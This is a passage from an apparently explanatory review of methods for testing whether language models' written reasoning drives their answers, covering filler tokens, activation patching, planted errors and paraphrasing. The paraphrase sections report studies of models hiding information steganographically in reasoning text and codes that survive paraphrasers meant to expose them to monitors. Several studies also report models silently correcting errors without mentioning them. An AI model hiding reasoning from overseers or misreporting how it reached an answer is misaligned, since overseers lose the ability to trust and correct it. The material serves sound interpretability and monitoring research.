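At least some of the gain comes from computation the model does while processing the filler. Brauer and colleagues asked questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and could read intermediate values, such as his age of 35, from the model's activations at the filler dots. They then copied the activations at 100 dots from one question into the run for another. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

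But that isn't the whole explanation, because when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from receiving any information about the question, the gain remained on multiplication without solved examples. They suggest the filler may have shifted the model's attention or changed the position of the answer.

Filler is therefore no longer a neutral stand-in for missing reasoning. The invented model described earlier got 60% of answers right after dots, which gave an effect of 0.36. That effect would fall to 0.26 if the dots helped the model reach 70%, and rise to 0.56 if they distracted it and accuracy fell to 40%, even though the model used its own trace in the same way. Testing the model with neither reasoning nor filler would show how much the dots themselves changed its accuracy.

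The original conclusion, that extra tokens alone don't explain why reasoning helps, still largely holds for Greenblatt's competition problems. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of them when it could reason in writing, so filler gave only about an eighth of the improvement that written reasoning did.

### Removing the reasoning inside the network

Researchers can also leave the text alone and remove the reasoning from the model's activations. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, tried this on eight questions with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. They ran each question with and without a reasoning trace. In the run with the trace, they replaced the hidden states (the vectors the model computes at each layer) at the trace's tokens with matched states from the other run. They then measured how far the log-probability of a fixed answer fell.

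As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random tokens outside the trace. With Δ for each drop, and any rise counted as zero, their score for the influence of the reasoning is:

CMI = max(0, Δ_trace − Δ_control) / (Δ_trace + Δ_control)

A tiny constant keeps the denominator above zero. Drops of 3 and 1 give a score of 0.5, while drops of 3 and 3 give 0. A score of 0 can therefore mean that replacing the reasoning did a lot of damage, but no more than replacing other tokens did.

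Averaged over layers, both factual questions scored 0, as did one of the three arithmetic questions and one of the three logic questions. The other arithmetic questions scored 0.08 and 0.13, and the other logic questions scored 0.37 and 0.56. The paper's text gives the highest average as 0.375, which conflicts with its table. In four of the eight questions, some group of layers scored the maximum of 1, so the answer depended strongly on the reasoning at those depths.

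Eight questions are far too few to establish Sathyanarayanan and colleagues' conclusion that models mostly bypass their written reasoning. Even with the trace intact, the model gave the fixed answers very low probabilities, at most about five in a million, perhaps partly because the answers were long strings. The score therefore tracks small changes in the probability of answers the model would hardly ever give word for word.

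*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) recommends replacing activations because this avoids unfamiliar text, but the mixture of activations can be just as unfamiliar to the model. Baherwani and colleagues found that using animal names as filler helped Qwen3-235B a lot, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. They then put activations from the animal-name run into the Fibonacci run. Doing this in the first third of the network recovered more than 90% of the difference in performance between the two. Doing it in the last quarter made performance worse than leaving the Fibonacci run alone, even though both sets of activations came from ordinary runs.

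Brauer and colleagues saw similar damage when they moved activations between systems of equations. The answer changed in 34.7% of cases, but it became the other question's answer in only 6.4%. Most of the other changes were errors.

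## Planting an error in the reasoning

A planted error supplies wrong information, whereas truncation and filler only withhold information. The error can therefore mislead even a model that could have multiplied 17 by 24 without written working.

### One mistaken sentence

Lanham and colleagues ran this test alongside early answering. They gave a language model a few worked examples and had it write a mistaken version, at most 30 tokens long, of one sentence from the trace. The assistant then continued the trace from the mistaken sentence and gave its answer. They estimated that at least 80% of the mistakes were plausible.

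In one example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The assistant had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. The mistaken sentence changed 24% to 20%, and the assistant then calculated 6%. None of the options was 6%, so it chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues present this as the assistant picking the option closest to its result, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. If the assistant had picked 7.2%, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the assistant had followed the error.

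The score is again the area over the curve, with the position of the mistake in place of the point of the cut.

| Task | Early answering | Planted mistake |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text endings) | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 |
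| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The eight tasks rank in nearly the same order under both tests, but the test with planted mistakes gives higher scores on all of them, by 0.05 to 0.11. On ARC Easy, the assistant got 96% of the questions right without a reasoning trace, so it hardly needed the reasoning, yet a false sentence in it could still mislead the assistant.

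Answers misled by the mistake may not account for the whole difference. Lanham and colleagues compared each regenerated trace with the original run, so random sampling alone would have changed some answers. Early answering also includes the complete trace, whose answer always matches the original, while a trace with a mistake in its last sentence may lead to a different answer.

### Small changes to numbers

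Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, made errors in mathematical traces without a second model. They added a random whole number from −3 to 3, but not zero, to the numbers in a step, and deleted the step if it had no numbers. The model then had to answer straight after that step. Zhao and colleagues recorded the probability of the answer it had given after its complete trace, and combined four such probabilities into a True-Thinking Score:

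TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(a | C, s) − P(a | C, s′)| + |P(a | C′, s) − P(a | C′, s′)| )

Here a is the model's answer after the complete trace, s is the step, and C is everything the model wrote before s. s′ and C′ are the versions with altered numbers. The question stays in the model's context throughout.

The score includes the second difference because a trace often contains the same result twice. Suppose a trace for 17 × 24 reaches 408 and then checks it another way. With the earlier steps intact, the model might give 408 a probability of 0.98, and altering the check might lower this only to 0.96, because the earlier steps already contain the total. With wrong numbers in the earlier steps, the model might give 408 a probability of 0.70 after a correct check and 0.10 after an altered one. The score is then ½ (0.02 + 0.60) = 0.31. The first difference alone would have made the check look useless.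 Zhao and colleagues say the first difference tests whether the step is necessary and the second tests whether it is sufficient.

They call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. For a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, only 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3.

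"Decorative" is too strong for some of these steps. As in early answering, a model stopped at an early step may be unable to finish the problem whether or not that step is correct. The step then scores near zero even if every later step depends on it. This would also help explain why later steps scored higher on average. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal pathways.

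They did find that low-scoring steps are often dispensable. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and asked for the answer again, the model kept most of its accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. But a step the model no longer needs once the trace is written may still have helped it write the later steps.

Small offsets can still produce obvious errors. In one trigonometry trace, they changed sin² x and cos² x to sin⁵ x and cos⁴ x, and the probability of the answer moved by a few trillionths at most. The answer may not have depended on that step, or the model may have ignored the step because the error was obvious.

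### Repaired errors and unread errors

A correct answer after a planted error is ambiguous, because a model that reads and corrects the error gets the same score as one that never uses its chain of thought.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often each outcome occurs. They planted an error in a trace that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after the error and let the model continue. On mathematics problems they changed a number or an operation. On other questions they used five kinds of verbal error, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, then sorted the continuations. The table covers 21,238 continuations, all from Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

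| Questions | Usual accuracy | Right answer, error not mentioned | Right answer, error pointed out | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu call the silent cases "bypass" and take them as evidence that the written reasoning did not determine the answer. They argue that a model forced to continue has no chance to work the answer out again from the question, but the question is still in its context. If an error changes a 2 from the question to a 7, the model can copy the 2 back in its next line and otherwise keep working from its trace, which would also count as bypass.

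Models can also repair an error as late as the final answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write an arithmetic error for each question, such as 3 + 4 = 6, then placed it at the start of the model's reasoning. In 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 carried the error through to a wrong conclusion at the end of their reasoning but then gave the correct final answer. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected it within its reasoning more often, in 42.7% of cases, and recovered only in the final answer in 20.1%.

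These models may have discarded the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again while writing the final answer. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the question, leaving the model only the faulty trace, and the same pattern persisted. The models can therefore recover a correct answer from a faulty trace, presumably because it still contains the numbers from the question and some correct steps. When the question is visible, they could be either recovering the answer from the trace or solving the problem again.

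### Whether a repair counts as faithful

Khanzadeh counts every repair as unfaithful. In Project Ariadne, the contradicting step can reverse a fact or swap cause and effect, though the published experiment only reversed a step's logic. A new answer that is too similar to the old one counts as a violation. The violation rate was 96% for science questions, 92% for general knowledge and 20% for mathematics. Khanzadeh saw that the agent often spotted the contradiction in its next steps and returned to its usual answer, and considers this good for accuracy but "catastrophic" for faithfulness. On this view, if reasoning produces an answer, contradicting the reasoning must change it.

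That standard would also fail a pupil who finds and corrects a mistake in his working, even though he has clearly read it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) therefore calls a recovery faithful if the model points out the error and unfaithful if it reaches the right answer without mentioning it. Yee, Li and colleagues had people read every response because they couldn't build an accurate automatic classifier.

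Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, built the same distinction into their test. They set four requirements for an inserted step:

- It can spread into the later reasoning.
- It has a meaningful connection to the reasoning.
- It contains a pattern that another language model can check for.
- It affects the final conclusion.

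An irrelevant fact would fail the second and probably the fourth.

To meet these requirements, they planted errors where a model restates the options of a multiple-choice question. One version of the inserted step gives every option a new letter. The other alters the option the model had chosen so that it is no longer correct. If the model points out the change, it should keep its original conclusion. If it goes along with the change, it should switch to the matching new letter in the first version, or drop the altered option in the second. Any other response counts as unfaithful, including returning to the original options without mentioning the change.

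Each change was written either as a continuing step, which began "Let me check the options again", or as a backtracking step, which began "Wait, a reliable external correction has just come in." The table shows the share of faithful responses for two of the six models, averaged over three positions in the trace. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and the MMLU questions are about global facts.

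| Model and questions | New letters, continuing | New letters, backtracking | Altered option, continuing | Altered option, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B, GPQA | 46.4% | 62.9% | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 40.4% | 68.8% | 54.3% | 68.9% |
| R1-32B, MMLU | 52.0% | 79.7% | 72.7% | 67.7% |
| QwQ-32B, MMLU | 41.4% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 73.2% |

Across the six models, backtracking steps scored higher in 21 of 24 comparisons. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models sometimes overlook a continuing step and keep to their existing reasoning, whereas a backtracking step makes them reconsider. However, only the backtracking step includes a claim that it comes from a reliable outside source, so the models may have been responding to that claim rather than to the form of the step.

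### A flawed argument from another model

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) planted a whole argument instead of a single step. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 8,499 questions, and screening with GPT-5 left 7,186. The questions cover seven tasks, from writing code to legal decisions. The argument goes at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model continues from there. Han and colleagues tested 12 open models and counted only cases where the argument opposed the conclusion the model had reached by itself.

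For a model to count as faithful on a question, it has to meet two conditions:

- With and without the planted argument, it sticks to one position from the reasoning to the answer, or explains what was wrong when it departs from it.
- With the argument, the conclusion of its new reasoning or its final answer differs from the original one.

By this definition, 49.7% of the cases were unfaithful. The share of faithful cases was lowest for code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest for legal decisions (70.2%).

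The first condition separates stated from silent corrections. A model passes if it identifies the flaw and rejects the argument, but fails if it switches to another conclusion without explanation. Silent switches and similar inconsistencies after the planted argument were the main source of failures. However, a model that identifies the flaw and then returns to its original conclusion and answer fails the second condition because neither has changed, so RFEval counts even a fully explained correction as unfaithful.

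A model that follows the flawed argument to its wrong conclusion, however, counts as faithful. On the logic task, where the answer is true or false, the score therefore roughly measures how often the argument misled the model. Qwen3-32B scored 88.6% and gpt-oss-120b 8.6%. Qwen3-32B's average response on this task also shrank from 1,608 tokens to 47 when it started from the flawed argument, so it apparently treated the argument as finished reasoning and hardly checked it.

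The same problem affects the comparison of training methods. Adding reinforcement learning to supervised training lowered MiMo-7B's score from 60.1% to 46.3% and Olmo-3-7B's from 61.4% to 50.9%. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct final answers, and Han and colleagues suspect that this favours correct answers over coherent reasoning. They may be right, but the scores would also fall if the models had become better at catching errors.

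The low scores for code and mathematics may come partly from weak substitute arguments, which are easier to reject. Human reviewers checked a sample of the flawed arguments and approved them in 13 of 20 judgements for code and 15 of 20 for mathematics, compared with 19 or 20 out of 20 for every other task.

Even with a better definition, it is hard to tell stated repairs from silent ones automatically. When Jia and Mu gave their judge four different versions of its instructions, the share of continuations it labelled silent, among those that did not end in a wrong answer, ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who read 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them, and they found fewer stated corrections than the judge had with its usual instructions. Jia and Mu base their main conclusions on the share of wrong answers, which does not depend on the judge's instructions.

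### Size, position and room for repair

A larger error is easier to notice. Yee and colleagues took maths traces written by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B and added either 1 or 101 to a number that the solution depended on. All three models recovered more often from the larger error, so a test with large errors would make their answers look less dependent on the trace. GPT-4 pointed out more of the large errors and silently repaired fewer, while most of the additional recoveries by the other two models were silent.

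When Yee and colleagues also garbled ten characters earlier in the trace, without changing any numbers, all three models recovered from the numerical error more often. A clumsy edit can therefore make a model rely less on the whole trace, which lowers the measured effect of the planted error.

GPT-4 recovered most often when it could look up the correct number earlier in the question or the trace. It recovered less often when a wrong result appeared for the first time in the trace, and least often when the same wrong result appeared twice. The repeated error affected stated recoveries much more than silent ones.

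The position of an error also matters. In Xiong and colleagues' test, among models that went along with the changed options, early changes were more likely to move the conclusion as expected. When a model explicitly corrected the change, it returned to its original conclusion more reliably if the change came near the end. A model that repairs an early error may still adopt a wrong final result. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often adopted an altered result at the end of a trace even though the steps before it were correct.

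Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left no room for repair. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and measured how much of its confidence in the correct answer the model lost:

Loss = 100 × (m_intact − m_corrupted) / |m_intact|

Here m is the model's raw output score for the correct answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. Ye and colleagues divided each difference by a constant meant to make different models comparable, but the constant cancels out of the ratio. They discarded errors that changed the number of tokens by more than two or made the text much less predictable to the model. For arithmetic, the limit was 1.5 times the original perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model.

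On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost more than 96% of their lead on average. In Jia and Mu's test, which let the model continue, only 3.9% of the errors planted in GSM8K traces led to a wrong answer. The models and the scores differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the gap probably arises because Jia and Mu's models could repair the error. The deleted steps also contribute to the loss, because the model has to answer from a trace that is unfinished as well as faulty.

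In this test, errors had the greatest effect when placed 70% to 85% of the way through the trace. Ye and colleagues conclude that later steps contribute little. But the result also depends on where the model has to answer. A late error comes right before the answer, whereas after an early error the model still has most of the calculation to do and may start again from the question.

Gemma-2-9B reacted in the opposite direction on a set of logic puzzles. It answered 99% of them correctly, and corrupting its reasoning increased the correct answer's lead by about half. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's answers don't depend on its reasoning, but an edit that shifts the model's confidence this much clearly has an influence. Under the True-Thinking Score, which ignores the direction of a change, the same shift would be evidence that the step matters.

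Task difficulty also affects how often an error leads to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu found that numerical errors led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on the multistep arithmetic problems in BBH, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K. In their statistical analysis, the task explained far more of the variation than the kind of error did. But on those arithmetic problems, errors in words led to wrong answers in only about a fifth of cases. A researcher who had used only errors in words would have concluded that the model depended much less on its trace for arithmetic.

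### Planted errors and the model's own

Silent repair seems to be much rarer when nobody has planted an error. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a search for cases in which a model corrected a mistake in its own reasoning without saying so. The search found such cases only on problems that the models had probably seen in training.

Phan and colleagues also tested their models on unaltered GSM8K questions. DeepSeek-R1's 8-billion-parameter distilled model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of the questions, including 1.9% of all questions where it still gave the correct answer. It therefore recovered from about one in nine of its own wrong conclusions, and the larger models recovered from a smaller share. With planted errors, these models silently recovered in more than half of all cases.

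Part of this difference comes from the questions used. A model mostly makes its own mistakes on questions it finds hard, where it may not know the correct answer. Researchers plant errors in the reasoning for questions it can usually solve, so it is much more likely to notice that something is wrong.

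## Rewording the reasoning

A paraphrase should change only the wording of a step, whereas a planted error changes its meaning. Researchers use paraphrases to look for a code hidden in the wording, and as a control to measure how much editing alone changes the model's answer.

The two purposes conflict because they require opposite interpretations of the same result. Suppose a model correctly answers 408 after its own working for 17 × 24, but gets the answer wrong when that working is replaced with "Seventeen twenties make 340 and seventeen fours make 68". The original digits may have carried a code that the rewording destroyed, the paraphraser may have left out something the model needed (in this case the final sum), or the model may be worse at continuing from numbers written as words. The rewording has failed as a harmless control in all three cases, but it has revealed a code only in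 the first.

### Looking for information hidden in the wording

Lanham and colleagues had two reasons to suspect that a model might encode information in the wording of its reasoning. Training on human feedback may favour short answers, which would push the model to pack more into fewer words. It may also penalise certain kinds of reasoning, which the model would then have a reason to disguise.

Lanham and colleagues prompted the paraphraser to convey "exactly the same information" in different words. It reworded the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and the assistant continued from each reworded version. They hid the question from the paraphraser to keep it from steering the text towards the correct answer. They never reworded a whole trace, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and the assistant would have repeated it.

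Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, however much of the trace was reworded. The test also measured how often the answer matched the original one. If the wording held a code, a partial paraphrase would corrupt the message and the assistant would have to reconstruct its reasoning, so the match rate should stay flat or fall as the paraphrase gets longer. Instead, it mostly rose smoothly, presumably because each extra sentence, even reworded, settled more of the argument. Six-sentence traces on the algebra and logic tasks were slight exceptions, with flatter curves at the start.

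The much longer traces of reasoning models leave more room for a code in the wording. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then trained one copy of the underlying base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies did almost equally well on MATH. Assuming that the paraphrases had broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and later reasoning, Roger estimated that hidden reasoning could account for at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with more than 50 for reasoning as a whole.

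In this design, each copy writes its own trace from start to finish, so neither has to continue from unfamiliar text. Roger also considered paraphrasing each paragraph while the model was still reasoning, but early trials suggested that this would distract it. Even without paraphrasing, asking the model to put its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%.

### Codes that survive a paraphrase

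Anthropic later used Roger's method to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. The method assumes that paraphrasing removes any code. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues tested that assumption in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026). They trained a model to summarise loan applications while marking the applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, in one of six ways. The model also learned to accept or reject applications based on the summaries. Nationality fully determined the correct decision, while the finances alone predicted it about 70% of the time.

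With the original summaries, the model always decided correctly. Two paraphrasers then reworded 1,000 summaries for each code. The mild one used a prompt adapted from Roger's, and the strong one was told to change formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure wherever they might carry a code. A language model judged whether a sample of the paraphrases kept the meaning.

| How the summary marks nationality | Correct decisions, mild paraphrase | Correct decisions, strong paraphrase | Meaning kept, strong paraphrase |
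|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or small letters | 100% | 61% | 88% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% | 88% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 76% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% | 84% |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | 100% | 95% | 81% |
| Favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 86% |

The mild paraphraser fully removed only one code, the one based on active and passive voice. The strong one disrupted all four codes that used format or wording, but it also damaged the content. In one summary, it turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones, and in another it turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". Neither paraphraser did much to the last two codes, which consist of what the summary claims, because a paraphrase that keeps the meaning has to keep them too.

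Either result of a paraphrase test is therefore ambiguous. Accuracy may hold because there was no code or because the code survived, and it may fall because the paraphraser removed a code or damaged the content. Anwar and colleagues planted their codes through training, and they acknowledge that codes a model develops by itself may be noisier and easier to destroy.

Hidden reasoning also seems to be difficult for models. In *NEST* (2026), the accuracy of models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 fell sharply when they had to solve one problem in an acrostic while openly answering another question. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that models learn to reason in an openly illegible code more easily than inside innocent-looking text. So when a paraphrase lowers accuracy, it is more likely to have removed content or disturbed the style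 than to have broken a hidden code.

### Seven edits to the reasoning of nine models

Von Recum and colleagues used paraphrasing as one of their harmless edits. They tested nine open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 competition maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. All nine models had solved every problem, so errors after an edit were probably not due to the question's difficulty.

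The researchers cut each trace at the step closest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven edits, and had the same model write eight continuations. This produced about 2.9 million continuations. The edits fell into three groups:

- Harmless edits: a correct next step written by another model, or a paraphrase.
- Noise: random characters mixed into a step until they made up a third of it, or a Wikipedia paragraph in place of the step.
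- Misleading edits: a wrong next step, a false mathematical fact, or the opening of a reasoning trace about an unrelated topic.

The paraphraser, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rewrote everything up to the cut, while each of the other edits affected only one step.

The models usually recovered. On maths problems, every model's recovery score after a false fact placed 10% of the way through was within 0.03 of its score after a correct step at the same point. On logic problems, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B still answered 99% correctly after five wrong steps with a paragraph of their own reasoning between them. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63% after one wrong step to 46% after five. Recovery could also make the traces much longer. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph more than tripled their length on average, although two models accounted for much of that increase.

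Paraphrasing lowered maths accuracy more consistently than any other edit. The table gives recovery scores on maths problems, where 1 is perfect. "Early" means 10% of the way through the trace, "late" means 90%, and the last column averages all five positions. The seven edits don't include restarting from the untouched trace, so the added correct step is the closest thing to a baseline.

| Model | Correct step, early | Paraphrase, early | Paraphrase, late | Trace length after paraphrase |
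|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.851 | 0.791 | 0.945 | −37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.974 | 0.863 | 0.973 | −60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.990 | 0.813 | 0.969 | −62% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.988 | 0.832 | 0.971 | −35% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.933 | 0.779 | 0.962 | −61% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.993 | 0.804 | 0.944 | +238% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.919 | 0.913 | 0.918 | +331% |
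| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.997 | −22% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.991 | −44% |

An early paraphrase lowered the scores of six models by 0.06 to 0.19 and barely affected the other three. Those three had other weaknesses. EXAONE's score fell to 0.487 after an early switch to an unrelated topic, and QwQ's fell to 0.765 after a late Wikipedia paragraph. Paraphrasing did less harm on science and logic problems, where only some models' scores fell noticeably.

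Content lost in paraphrasing can explain only part of the drop in accuracy on maths problems. GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrased maths traces with the originals and judged 93 of them equivalent. Even if the other seven had all led to wrong answers, accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.07, and five models lost at least 0.11. Paraphrasing the first tenth of a trace also did more harm than paraphrasing the first nine tenths, even though the longer paraphrase was more likely to lose content. This comparison is weaker evidence, because a model that is nearly finished has less left to get wrong.

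### Doubts that do work

Von Recum and colleagues think the paraphrases did harm by removing expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check". They had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit suggested that the earlier reasoning was wrong or irrelevant. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences did. This share rose after edits other than paraphrasing, most after noise and misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was also slightly higher in traces that went on to reach the correct answer.

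Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The share was only 0.068 in the paraphrased text and 0.076 in the sentences that the models wrote next, so the models continued in the paraphraser's more confident style. In one original trace, the model planned to split a two-digit number into its digits, then wrote "maybe there's a simpler way" and "Let me see." In the paraphrase, which has the same mathematics, the model doesn't pause to reconsider and decides to use the number directly, "for simplicity".

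In a validation test, the labelling model identified nearly all the sentences that expressed doubt but also flagged 24 of 200 that expressed none. Some of the 0.153 may therefore be false alarms, and the drop after paraphrasing is more informative than either figure alone.

A model that doubts less may also check less and stop sooner. Von Recum and colleagues report that paraphrasing the first tenth made traces 59% to 61% shorter in four out of five models. The averages in the table are more mixed, and changes in length don't consistently match changes in accuracy. QwQ's traces shrank by 44% with almost no loss of accuracy, so some of what it left out was probably unnecessary. Nemotron's traces more than tripled in length, yet it lost more accuracy than any other model. Phi-4's traces also grew much longer, but they grew even more after each of the other six edits, so we can infer little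 about paraphrasing from that increase. Premature stopping may explain the R1 models' errors, but it can't explain Nemotron's.

To test the role of doubt more directly, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each edit, on the logic problems only. After an early paraphrase, this raised the share of problems that the models solved in at least five of eight attempts by an average of 3.0 percentage points, but after a late one it made almost no difference. The largest gain, 20.5 points, came after an early switch to an unrelated topic, where "Wait" presumably helped the models notice that they had left the problem. A prompt to reconsider can evidently help, but the paraphrases had done most of their harm on maths problems, where the researchers didn't try adding "Wait".

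The experiment also didn't isolate doubt from everything else that a paraphrase changes. A further test could use two versions of the original trace, one with only the doubts deleted and one with everything except the doubts reworded. If only the doubts matter, deleting them should lower accuracy and rewording the rest should not.

Still, the results make paraphrasing a poor control for most of these models. "Wait" conveys no fact about the problem, but it can make a model go back over its work, so the style of a trace is part of how the model reaches its answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 0.990 after an early false fact and 0.813 after an early paraphrase. A researcher who used the paraphrase as the baseline would conclude that the false fact had raised the model's math score by about 0.18. A researcher looking for hidden information in the trace might take the lower score after paraphrasing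 as evidence of it.

### Checking the paraphrase

Von Recum and colleagues prompted the paraphraser to keep "every single piece of information" and the order of the steps, but didn't mention doubts. GPT-5.1 also checked the results by comparing the reasoning steps, so a paraphrase could pass without a single "wait". A better prompt would include an instruction to keep each doubt in its place, and the researcher could then run the same doubt classifier on the original and the paraphrase.

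Counting doubts isn't enough, because a paraphraser can also make them stronger. In one of Roger's examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly works out that csc 330° is −2, then writes "Actually, hang on" and rechecks its computation. The paraphrase replaces the hesitation with "This is wrong". A classifier would count both as doubt, but the paraphrase now contains a false statement. A model trained on such paraphrases gave the correct sine and cosine of 330° and immediately declared them wrong. Average accuracy hardly fell, perhaps because the models had learned from thousands of examples how to continue after such remarks. A model that has such a remark inserted into its own trace for the first time has not had that training.

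Anwar and colleagues checked in two ways whether paraphrasing preserved meaning. A language model compared each sampled summary with its paraphrase, looking for changed financial facts, changed employment details, and anything added or dropped. They also had a separate model make loan decisions from 2,000 summaries without a code, before and after paraphrasing. These summaries had no code to lose, so any change in the decisions had to come from the content or the style. The strong paraphraser lowered overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%. But accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applications that should be rejected and rose from 71% to 74% on those that should be accepted. Vague wording had hidden high expenses and other warning signs, which pushed decisions toward acceptance. A small change in overall accuracy can therefore hide a larger shift in one direction.

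A paraphrase used to look for a code also has to change the wording enough. Anwar and colleagues measured this by counting pairs of adjacent words that didn't appear in the original. Depending on the code, 27% to 54% of the pairs were new in the mild paraphrases, and 68% to 84% in the strong ones. The paraphraser that left most codes intact also kept much of the original phrasing. Heavy rewording doesn't have this benefit when the paraphrase is a control, and it is more likely to lose content.

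Length is the simplest thing to check, and it matters because a summary can drop intermediate results and an expanded version can supply steps the model never wrote. Roger discarded any trace whose paraphrase was at least 25% shorter or longer than the original, which removed about 10% of the traces. But a paraphrase of similar length can still change how much the model writes afterwards, as it did for most of von Recum and colleagues' models, so researchers need to measure the length of the paraphrase and the length of what follows separately.

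### Paraphrasing a trace that is hard to read

If the original trace is unreadable, the purpose of a paraphrase changes again: it should make the reasoning clear to others without taking it away from the model. To measure this, Anwar and colleagues compare how much a trace helps the model that wrote it with how much it helps an outside model that doesn't know the code:

Gap = 1 − (outside model's gain) / (original model's gain)

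Each gain is the increase in accuracy from seeing the trace. The gap is 0 if the trace helps both models equally and 1 if it helps only the model that wrote it.

Researchers trained a small model to track a coin through a series of flips, using "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The model's own traces raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. A version that had never learned the codewords gained only about 4 points from the same traces, so the gap was 0.92 of the original gain.

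A paraphraser can close this gap by translating the code or by destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained one to make the gap small, with a penalty for changing the original model's answer, which discouraged destroying the code. This paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap, mainly by making the traces more useful to the outside model. A second paraphraser, trained without the goal of closing the gap, helped the outside model much less. Letting the outside model reason longer about a coded trace also narrowed the gap, and the model often worked out explicitly what the codewords meant.

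Real traces are much messier than the coin task, which has only four codewords and a single fact to track. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage by OpenAI's o3 whose odd wording could be a code or a harmless habit. Even if the wording is only a habit, a paraphrase that tidies it up could disrupt the model's reasoning, just as removing the doubts did.

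## Using reasoning written for an altered question

To measure how much of a question's influence passes through the trace, a researcher needs the reasoning the model would have written if the question had been different. A paraphrase doesn't provide this because it is supposed to keep the original trace's meaning.

The textbook definition of the natural indirect effect, as in *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017), calls for the reasoning a model writes for an altered question. The researcher alters the question, collects the resulting trace, and places it under the original question. The model writes the substitute trace, so nobody has to invent one.

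### Vulcan and Neptune

Paul and colleagues ran this test on StrategyQA, GSM8K and a set of questions about cause and effect. One StrategyQA question was "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" The experiment had four steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote an altered question with a different answer, here by replacing Vulcan with Neptune. For GSM8K, the researchers automatically replaced the numbers in the problem.
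2. The researchers removed invalid or poor questions by hand.
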